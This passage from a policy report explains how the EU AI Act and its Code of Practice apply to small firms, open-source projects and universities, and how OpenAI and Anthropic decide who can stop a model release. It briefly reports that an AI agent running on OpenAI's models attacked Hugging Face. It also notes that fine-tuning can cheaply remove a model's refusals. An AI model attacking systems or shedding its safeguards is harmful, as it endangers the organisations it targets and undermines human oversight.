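The laboratory would probably still qualify on the numbers alone, though somebody could object that this defeats the purpose. The recitals say that the definition should exclude groups whose economic power exceeds that of genuine SMEs, and that only firms which really need the advantages should get them. This would be a decent argument in a borderline case, but both remarks introduce the rules on ownership and don't set a separate wealth test.

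Rich firms can lose the status through their ownership. If another enterprise holds 25% or more of the laboratory's capital or votes, the two are "partner enterprises", and the laboratory must add a proportional share of the other's staff, turnover and balance sheet to its own. If the other enterprise holds a majority of the votes, can appoint most of the board or has a dominant influence by contract, the two are "linked enterprises", and the laboratory must add all of the other's figures. Firms can also be linked through a person. A founder who controls both the laboratory and a data-centre company that supplies it would probably have to count them together, because they work in neighbouring markets.

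Venture capital firms, institutional investors, universities and non-profit research centres may hold 25% or more of a firm without becoming its partners, as long as they are not linked to it. The Commission presumes that they have no dominant influence if they stay out of the firm's management. But with a few exceptions, a firm can't be an SME if public bodies control 25% or more of it.

| Developer | Class |
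|---|---|
| 50 staff, no sales, €1 billion in cash, owned by its founders | SME |
| The same, but a venture capital firm owns 30% and stays out of management | SME |
| The same, but a cloud company with 100,000 staff owns 30% | Neither, because it must add 30,000 staff |
| The same, but the cloud company owns 24% | SME |
| 600 staff, sales of €140 million, €3 billion in cash, no large shareholder | SMC |
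| 600 staff, sales of €400 million, €3 billion in cash, no large shareholder | Neither |

A growing firm keeps its SME status until it has exceeded the ceilings in two consecutive accounting periods. A laboratory that went from 50 to 400 staff during 2026 would keep the status until it closed its accounts for 2027, and it could release several models before then. Firms may also declare their own status, subject to later checks.

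The SMC class may grow. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* reports that in June 2026 negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to define SMCs in other EU laws as firms with fewer than 1,000 employees and either a turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million. Some national delegations had already asked for a limit of 1,000 employees (Council of the EU, 2025). The aim is to spare firms a sudden jump in obligations when they outgrow SME status, according to A&O Shearman's *EP reaches provisional agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). The AI Act's definition, published a month after the provisional agreement, kept the lower figures.

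### What it costs to cross the threshold

A firm with 50 staff can afford to train a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations. The final training run takes the almost 800 years of chip time mentioned earlier, or about 7 million hours. If the firm rents chips at $2 to $3 an hour, the run costs $14 million to $21 million.

Figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek provide a rough check on this. It reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The model uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each piece of text and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per piece, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. At the same rate, a training run that reached the threshold would cost about $17 million. Both dollar figures leave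 out salaries, data, failed attempts and earlier experiments, so the real budget is several times larger, though it would still be a small part of a billion euros.

Such firms exist. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion that September. Magic, a start-up that builds models for programming, announced $320 million of new investment in August 2024 and described itself as 23 people with 8,000 chips. At the same speed per chip, those chips would reach the threshold in 36 days. Both firms may have changed a lot since then, and their status under EU law would depend on who owns them. But a firm's headcount is clearly a poor guide to how capable a model it can train.

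### What small developers write down

A signatory must describe in its safety framework how it allocates the four responsibilities, and must give the AI Office the unredacted text. It has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under the Code, Mistral, the best-known European signatory, must therefore tell the AI Office who owns and who monitors the risks of any model it has with systemic risk, but it doesn't have to put names or job titles in a public summary.

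Magic, a very small developer, drew up its own policy in July 2024, before the Code existed. Its engineering team, with help from outside advisers, tests the models on programming tasks. If a model exceeds certain scores, the team must tell the leadership and the board at once, and tests for dangerous capabilities follow. The policy also provides for a staff member to report to the board every quarter.

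Under this policy, the board hears about risks on a fixed schedule, which the Code doesn't guarantee even at a large company. But the people who build the model also decide whether it has passed the limit. The policy also promises only that a member of staff will be responsible for the risks, whereas the Code requires every signatory, however small, to name an executive.

### Size or capability

Small firms objected to fixed roles from the start. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, answered the AI Office's survey on the first draft in November 2024. It asked the drafters to delete the provision on board responsibility, arguing that a risk committee may not suit every firm and would be "especially burdensome for SMEs". It also opposed adding more examples of good practice, arguing that everyone would treat them as compulsory, and said independent audits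 were prohibitively expensive for small firms.

The concern has some merit. A full-time risk officer and an auditor would make up 5% of B's staff but only 0.1% of A's, so such fixed posts favour companies that are already large. The group's worry about examples was also reasonable, since firms that follow a model arrangement are now presumed to comply with Measure 8.1.

The cost argument is weaker for developers at the compute threshold. If the two extra people cost $250,000 a year each, together they cost around 3% of the price of the final training run. A firm that can pay for the run can also pay for two more people, although it may struggle to find anyone who understands the models and prefers checking them to building them.

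ACT thought the third draft still held small firms to much the same standards as large ones in practice. The draft called for model tests of a quality comparable to work in leading scientific journals. A small firm without the money or expertise could do less, but it had to notify the AI Office and agree an alternative. ACT considered this procedure complicated and unpredictable because nobody had said which alternatives would be acceptable. The final Code no longer has the procedure, and it has no other size-based exception from the rules on rigorous testing, so the complaint may have left small firms with one fewer option.

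In August 2026, ACT | The App Association's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomed the extension of SME benefits to SMCs in the amended AI Act, which the association had pushed for. Most of these benefits, such as simpler technical documentation and quality management, concern high-risk AI systems. They don't help a developer with a dangerous general-purpose model, though the amended Act does settle whether that developer counts as an SMC under the Code.

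The argument against lighter rules for small firms is that a model that helps someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether 40 or 4,000 people built it. The second draft listed both stricter measures for higher risks and simpler compliance for small providers "where appropriate" as principles. The drafters never said which principle should prevail when a small firm has a very capable model. They may have thought the case too rare to matter, because they expected so few providers.

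The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The second draft warned that if there turned out to be more, later drafts might need more detailed tiers focused on the riskiest models. It is hard to tell whether the assumption has held, because the available counts are of models, not providers. The 33 models that Soder and Prović counted in 2025 could have come from 15 providers or fewer, since large developers have several each. But tens more models are expected to cross the threshold this year, so the upper limit of 15 looks doubtful, and the number of providers will soon exceed it unless the Commission raises the threshold.

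The chairs themselves proposed narrowing the group of providers. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they suggested a higher threshold, a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, and criteria based on capabilities. They also asked the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models. Any of these changes would help a small firm with an unremarkable model more than letting it go without a risk committee. A small firm with a frontier model would still be covered, which seems right.

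For such a firm, shorter reports and a single overseeing director are sensible concessions to a small staff, but the current relief goes too far in letting the research founder monitor their own research when the firm has a billion euros. The Commission could fix this without changing the definition of an SME by issuing guidance that developers above a certain level of funding or capability should assign research and its monitoring to different people. Some American state laws measure size by revenue, but that wouldn't help here because a laboratory without sales would count as small under either a revenue or a turnover test.

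Some of the Code's relief depends on a model's capability. If a new model is no more capable than an older "safe reference model" and brings no new dangers, its developer can skip the outside evaluation and the public summary. Large companies can use this easily because they may compare a new model with their own earlier ones. A newcomer has no earlier models, so it would need enough insight into somebody else's, including its architecture and safeguards. In practice, that probably means a model that a competitor has published openly and documented well. The security commitment is easier on newcomers because it doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

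## Non-profits, universities and open-source projects as model providers

The Code's lighter terms are for small companies, and organisation C is not a company. Its volunteers train models on university computers and publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run or change the model. Nobody at C has a job title, and C has no document setting out who takes the final decision. This becomes a legal problem only if the AI Act treats C, or somebody in it, as a provider.

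### When a free model is on the market

An organisation counts as a provider only if it places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays for it. A company that gives away a model to win customers for its cloud service is acting commercially. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, cites the European Commission's Blue Guide on product law, which says that non-profits can also act commercially if they operate in a business-related context. Authorities have to judge this case by case, looking at how regularly the organisation supplies the product, what the product is and what the organisation intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial.

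C releases a model about once a year and earns nothing from it, so it is probably outside the Act. But it shouldn't rely on this because, according to the guide, the limits of commercial activity are an open question. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which PPC Land reproduces, list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. The example doesn't mention money, although the guidelines add that readers should interpret it in line with the Act's definitions. C's case for being outside the Act would also be weaker if it sold technical support, or if a company that builds on its models paid C's bills.

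The Act separately exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* reads this generously, as covering models whose developers aim "primarily" to release them as scientific artefacts. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "sole". A university that publishes a model under a licence allowing commercial use, and invites companies to build on it, has at least two purposes. The guide's own table lists OLMo 2, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as covered by the Act. A laboratory that shares its weights only with other researchers has a much stronger claim to the exemption.

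### What an open-source licence removes

A project inside the Act can still avoid some duties by releasing its model under a free and open-source licence. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act contain the exemptions:

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
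| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The guidelines justify the exemptions on the grounds that open models support research and innovation, and that published weights, architecture and usage information already make a model transparent. This information reveals little about training data or copyright, so the duties on those two subjects remain. The exemptions end when a model poses systemic risk, because transparency does not make a dangerous model, such as one that can help someone make a pathogen, any safer.

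The exemptions apply only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer does not charge for any of this, even indirectly through advertising or compulsory support contracts. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless it serves only security. Optional paid services are allowed. The licence may exclude uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate.

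A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify. A professor who forbids commercial use out of caution may therefore have to write the full technical documentation that a colleague who allows all uses can omit. The professor would probably do better to rely on the research exemption, which a research-only licence supports.

### The provider in a collaboration

If a collaboration or consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the collaboration itself, according to PPC Land's copy of the guidelines. The Commission wants to assess this case by case. A platform that only hosts the uploaded model does not become its provider.

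If the coordinator is a university or a company, this rule at least identifies an organisation that can be found and made to pay. But a coordinator may know little about the parts that others built and can't give orders to their staff. The consortium's contract should therefore give the coordinator access to all test results and the right to hold back a release, because it will have to answer for both.

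At C, the coordinator is whoever keeps the list of tasks, perhaps a doctoral student. The Act's definition of a provider includes natural persons, so the student could personally become the provider. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which for the student would be €15 million. No sensible authority would demand that much from a volunteer, but the possible liability is a good reason to choose a coordinator deliberately. Treating C itself as the provider would formally spare the student, but the authorities would still need a person to contact.

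The university that lends C its computers probably isn't the provider either. It didn't develop the model or ask anyone else to, and the model doesn't carry its name. If C released the model as the university's own, with the university's agreement, the university could be the provider.

All of this rests on non-binding guidelines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

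### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most open-source developers download an existing model and train it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third of the computation that went into the original.

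If an open model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, C would become the provider of a modified version if it used more than 10^25 operations to modify it. Fine-tuning the model on Finnish law might take 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of that limit. If C can neither find out nor estimate the original's training compute, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for an original with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

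Modifiers who pass the limit must document only their own changes and the data they added. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk obligations. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed limiting these obligations, too, to the extent of the modification, "as appropriate".

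The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the modification makes it. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take as little computation as teaching it Finnish law, so a volunteer could do it without approaching the one-third limit. The guidelines call this limit "indicative", which would let the Commission treat the volunteer as a provider anyway. But the European Commission's FAQ omits that qualification and states that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third. The original developer is therefore the only party that clearly has to consider stripped safeguards, as the Code requires. The Code lists the ease of removing a model's guardrails as a source of systemic risk and calls for developers to test their safeguards against fine-tuning.

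Two other common techniques, merging and distillation, complicate the count. Hobbyists often merge models by averaging their weights, which takes very little computation. Under the guidelines, the training of all the merged weights counts towards the 10^25 threshold, so merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each would produce one of 1.2 × 10^25. It is less clear whether the person who merged them becomes a provider, because the one-third test includes only the modifier's own computation. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, and the training of the large model does not count. C could therefore produce a fairly capable model on borrowed machines while staying far below the threshold, and the model would be classed as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission designated it individually.

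### The executive that the Code assumes

If the Commission designated one of C's models, the Code would be the obvious way to comply. The lighter conditions described in the previous section are only for SMEs and small mid-caps, so C wouldn't get them for being a volunteer project or because of its licence. EU law counts any entity that engages in economic activity as an enterprise, whatever its legal form, so a non-profit can qualify if it is small enough. C probably would too, since a project commercial enough to be a provider is also likely to be economically active. A public university usually can't, because public bodies control it.

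Under the lighter conditions, one person could oversee C's risk management instead of a committee. But the conditions still assume a management body, which the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code defines as "a corporate organ appointed pursuant to national law". C has no such organ, because nobody at C is appointed under any law.

The consequences depend on which level of the organisation is missing. Measure 8.1 offers alternatives for some levels only:

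| Level in Measure 8.1 | Alternative in the text | What C could use |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Another suitable independent body", such as a council | Three outside researchers |
| Executive management | None | Nobody who fits the definition |
| Operational teams | None needed, since every developer has them | The volunteers who run the training |
| Internal and external assurance | Required only "if available" | Nobody, or a friendly auditor |

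C's lack of an executive affects two of the four responsibilities. Under the detailed arrangement, risk ownership, as well as support and monitoring, must be assigned to members of the management body in its executive function. C can find people to do this work, but they wouldn't be members of such a body, so C can't be presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

C can still comply under the general duty, which requires responsibilities "as suitable" for the signatory's structure. Under the ninth recital, the Code should be interpreted with a focus on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so the AI Office could accept whoever actually directs C's work as its executive. C would also need a flexible reading of Measure 8.2, which requires "management bodies" to oversee the allocation of resources and mentions no other body.

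This is probably an oversight. The drafters said in the second draft that they had reworked the commitment to fit governance models "without distinct board and executive functions". That describes an organisation in which one body does both jobs, which the glossary allows for. The drafters don't seem to have considered an organisation with no such body. A small change in wording would fix the problem, for instance one that lets "another suitable person or body" also perform the executive function.

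C could name the person who leads the training run as the risk owner and another volunteer as the monitor, and ask the three outside researchers to read their assessment. Nobody at C can order anybody else to do anything, and any volunteer with a copy of the weights can publish them, so these appointments would have little effect without control over the files. C should store the weights where few people can copy them and require both the owner and the monitor to approve the upload. It would also need to act quickly, because a signatory must approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

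The Code's terms fit a university better on paper, because it has a president or rector, often other senior managers, and usually a body that oversees them. But the vice-president for research may be responsible for thousands of projects and is used to letting professors decide what they publish. If the university just names the vice-president as the risk owner, it meets the formal condition even if no one senior has looked at the model.

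### Five developers without an ordinary company behind them

Real projects differ a lot in who could take on these responsibilities. The table applies the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek to a large model from each project:

| Project | Legal form | Who decides | Model | Operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | None; an open research workshop | Working groups, with Hugging Face as coordinator | BLOOM (2022) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4% |
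| EleutherAI | Informal group until 2023, then a US non-profit | At first the core volunteers, now the institute's leadership | GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI | US non-profit | A chief executive under a board | OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Joint effort of two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL | The initiative's leaders at both | Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
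| OpenEuroLLM | Consortium of 20 organisations | The partners, with Charles University in Prague as coordinator | Only small reference models by late 2025 | Far below the threshold | Close to 0% |

None of these models has reached the threshold for systemic risk. GPT-NeoX-20B is also below 10^23 operations, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a language model as general-purpose. The figures are rough and cover only the main training run, but an error of a few per cent wouldn't change the result for any model.

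BigScience and the early EleutherAI come closest to organisation C. BigScience was never a legal entity. More than a thousand researchers contributed to its model, BLOOM, which they trained on a French public supercomputer. Under the coordinator rule, the provider would probably be Hugging Face, a company with ordinary executives, which could have answered for the model. EleutherAI had no equivalent organisation when it released GPT-NeoX-20B. A cloud company supplied the chips, but volunteers who had met on a chat server decided to publish the model.

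The Allen Institute should have little difficulty assigning responsibility, since its chief executive and board can hold the same responsibilities as a company's. OpenEuroLLM's coordinator is easy to identify, but would have to answer for the work of 19 partners, some of them companies. Who counts as the coordinator of Apertus is open to interpretation, because two universities led the project together. The universities could settle this with a short agreement before the next model.

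That agreement may soon matter, because a successor to Apertus with about 60% more training computation would cross the threshold. Its capabilities would probably remain far behind those of the best commercial models, and *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* suggests that contesting the presumption of systemic risk may suit this kind of large research model. The universities would have to submit evidence, such as benchmark results, with their notification, and they would bear the burden of proof. The systemic-risk duties would apply in the meantime, so the universities would need someone responsible for meeting them even if they expected to win.

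Companies have already published the weights of models above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Its licence requires very large companies to ask Meta for separate permission, so the model doesn't count as open-source under the guidelines. As of August 2025, according to the guide on Hugging Face, no known model combined systemic risk with a truly open licence. A single upload could change that, and it is more likely to come from a company than from a university.

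### What a responsible person can do after release

The Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market. If the model runs only on the provider's own computers, the provider can do this within minutes. If the weights have been published, a recall removes the official copy but not the copies others have made. The person responsible can ask other platforms to delete their copies, but cannot remove copies from private computers. They also cannot withdraw the licence if the model was released under a common open licence such as Apache 2.0, because these licences are irrevocable.

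A developer that can't recall a model's weights can still warn users, release a corrected version and hold back a more capable successor. If the model turns out to be good at finding a certain type of software flaw, the developer can tell the makers of the affected software before many attackers notice. These steps require someone to read the emails that report problems.

The developer also has to find out about incidents involving its model. Unlike a company that runs its own model, an open project has no logs to search for misuse, so it depends on the other sources that the Code lists, including media and police reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents to them. For C, this could be as simple as putting a contact address on the download page and having two volunteers take turns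 checking it. The Code's deadlines for a first report can be as short as two days, and they still apply when the volunteers have exams.

Volunteers will find it even harder to meet long-term obligations than to act quickly. Signatories must keep their technical documentation for at least 10 years after release and their incident records for at least five. Monitoring should continue until the model is no longer available on the market, which is hard to determine when the weights have been published. C's doctoral students will have graduated long before these obligations end. The project could ask a university library or an established foundation to keep the records, and should do so before release, while people still remember where the files are.

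### What open-source groups asked for

The argument over special treatment began before the Act passed. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future, asked for proportional requirements that treated open-source development as a distinct case. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might regulate open-source projects as if they were commercial products, which would not suit individual developers and non-profit research organisations. The exemptions in the final Act partly meet the joint paper's request, at least below the threshold for systemic risk.

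The main dispute during the drafting of the Code was about which risks a developer must assess. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a comment on the first draft, complained that the list of risks followed the priorities of a few large developers and shut out smaller ones. It proposed that independent researchers study the risks together, coordinated for example by the AI Office's scientific panel, and that developers supply information and apply the findings. This would suit a project like C, which can share data about its model much more easily than it can run a biology laboratory.

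Hugging Face's comment on the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), was more critical. Of the four compulsory risks, the company accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to measure. It argued that the other three gave open developers "an impossible challenge", because there was no scientific consensus on how to show that they had done enough. It suggested making these three optional until a review two years later. It also doubted the drafters' assurance to critics that the rules would reach only 5 to 15 companies, since small teams were increasingly producing excellent models. Finally, it noted that the draft mostly used "proportionate" in relation to the risk, not to the type of developer.

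The growing number of models above the threshold supports the objection about small teams. The objection about loss of control is less convincing now. Hugging Face described that risk as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, but 16 months later an agent running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face also has an interest in the outcome, because it hosts the models that the rules would burden. The final Code kept all four risks compulsory. It recognises the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure but doesn't oblige anybody to share them with a project like C.

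Non-profits got little attention as organisations. When the drafters consulted on the first draft, they asked which incident-response processes suited open-source providers, and whether board-level duties should vary with size "or other relevant characteristics". They did not ask what a provider without a board should do. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* came closest, asking the AI Office to simplify compliance for SMEs "or other under-resourced actors". That last phrase would have covered a volunteer project or a university group, whatever its legal form. The final relief mentions only SMEs and small mid-caps.

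One reply to these requests is that developers who can't take a model back should check it more carefully before releasing it. A company that discovers a dangerous capability can promptly block it, but an open project can only warn people, so tests that would be prudent for the company are essential for the project. The Code supports this view to some extent, since it lists the way a developer releases a model among the sources of systemic risk and counts harm that is hard to reverse as an aggravating feature.

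Defenders of open release can answer that published weights allow far more people to look for faults. The drafters accepted part of this argument in the second draft, which counted releasing a model under an open-source licence as a way to give outside experts access after release. This works well for biased answers or insecure code, because users can switch to a corrected version, but not for a model that helps with biological weapons, because people who want that help will keep the old version. This objection seems right to me for models anywhere near the frontier, and it affects who should be responsible. An open project can do without a risk committee for most of the year, but when it uploads a model, at least one person other than the one who trained it needs the power to refuse the release.

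## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide who can stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down who may refuse a release. At each company, the chief executive has the main say over whether a model is released, and a separate body is responsible for protecting the company's mission. OpenAI's body can stop a release directly, while Anthropic's can only change who sits on the board. Both companies are public benefit corporations, a type of American company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

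### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's internal steps for handling risks of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development.

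If a new model can help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, OpenAI's framework rates it High. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the test results and then a report on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

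The advisory group can't block anything. OpenAI Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Its influence comes mostly from the record of its advice, because a chief executive who overrides the group has to expect that staff will find out. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

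OpenAI's framework requires a stop in one situation, when a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for that level.

The board is the last step in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board can reverse a decision. This text is out of date, because OpenAI has since reorganised and the committee has gained powers of its own. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

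### The committee's powers on paper

At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would be reviewing (OpenAI, 2024). Later that year, OpenAI followed the committee's own advice and re-formed it without Altman. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the news site The Decoder, the re-formed committee could delay a release along with the full board.

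Its present powers come from a bargain with two states. In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the following terms on safety:

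- The committee belongs to the non-profit. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the non-profit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
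- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The company must give the non-profit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the non-profit's board decides.

Delaware's conditions match these, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's compliance. Staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the review.

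The power to halt a model that has passed OpenAI's own tests is the most valuable of these terms, because OpenAI can change the thresholds. The Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then disclose the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. If Altman used this clause, the committee could still refuse the release.

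The approval right is harder to judge. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee must approve every major release in advance or may step in only when it is worried.

A board can dissolve an ordinary committee whenever it wants. OpenAI's committee has some outside protection, because the non-profit must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. If OpenAI weakened the committee without giving notice, the attorney general could sue, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute about the memorandum.

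OpenAI has a separate arrangement for the EU. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, identifies a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of its models there and gives that subsidiary's board oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes". A parent company normally appoints its subsidiary's directors, so an Irish board that tried to stop a model would be opposing people who can replace it. The safety committee does see material changes to the framework. The framework doesn't identify the executive who owns or monitors the risks, an omission the EU Code permits in a public summary.

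### Anthropic's officer and board

Anthropic's internal procedure comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. The October 2024 version let the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. Before releasing it, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they did not need either body's approval. The officer, whose job was to make sure the company followed the policy, was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer. The EU Code's detailed arrangement would not let one person hold both officer roles. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so these details may have changed.

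Anthropic's board can legally overrule the chief executive on a release, as on any other decision, but it is less clear whether the company expects it to. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen an explicit mandate for the board to take such decisions. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

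Anthropic's directors also have a different legal duty from OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They may delay a profitable model for safety reasons, and Anthropic warns investors that it might do so. But they must weigh the lost profit, which OpenAI's directors must ignore when they decide on safety.

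### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, who choose a growing share of the board. The trust could at first choose one of five directors and was due to choose three eventually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the trust could appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

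The seven co-founders control the other three seats through a company they jointly own. It holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote in that company. The ordinary shareholders together have the remaining 49.9%, so they can't win a general vote without the founders.

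The trust has no direct say over models or the chief executive's job, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elected to outvote the other three. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again, but that would probably take longer than most releases allow.

The trust's power over the board also has limits. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) complained in July that the trust's governing agreement was not public, that trustees served only one-year terms, and that shareholders had "little-understood powers" to override the trust. The October filing partly clarified those powers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, though employees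 will receive a class of share that votes only on certain limited matters. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises on the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer and staff |
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) |
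| Who can overrule them | The non-profit's safety committee | The board |
| Who chooses those people | The non-profit's board | The trust (four seats) and shareholders, with the founders in control (three seats) |
| What they must consider | Only the mission, on safety matters | Profit, affected people and the mission |

Suppose a director at each company learns on Monday that the safety tests for Thursday's release were too easy. At OpenAI, a majority of a small committee can require a delay. At Anthropic, the director would need four votes on a board that includes the chief executive and his sister, the company's president. A delay is still possible in three days, but more people have to agree to it, and they may consider the lost revenue.

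### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's board has used its strongest power only once, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. At the time, the board belonged to the non-profit, controlled the whole business and had the legal right to replace him.

The board could not make employees or investors accept its decision to remove Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and investors pressed for his reinstatement. He was back after four days, as Stokel-Walker recounts. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed, and he later joined the safety committee.

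An independent review found that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, so the episode isn't evidence of what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous model. It does show that a board has little power over a company whose staff are about to resign. The directors could choose a new chief executive, but they couldn't keep the researchers, without whom the company was worth very little. They also gave the staff almost no evidence for their accusation against Altman. A board that expects opposition needs to be able to explain its decision on the day it announces it.

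The committee's power to halt a release is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, even though it sounds smaller. Employees would mind a delay to one model much less than losing a leader they like. Few would resign over a month's delay, and some would welcome it.

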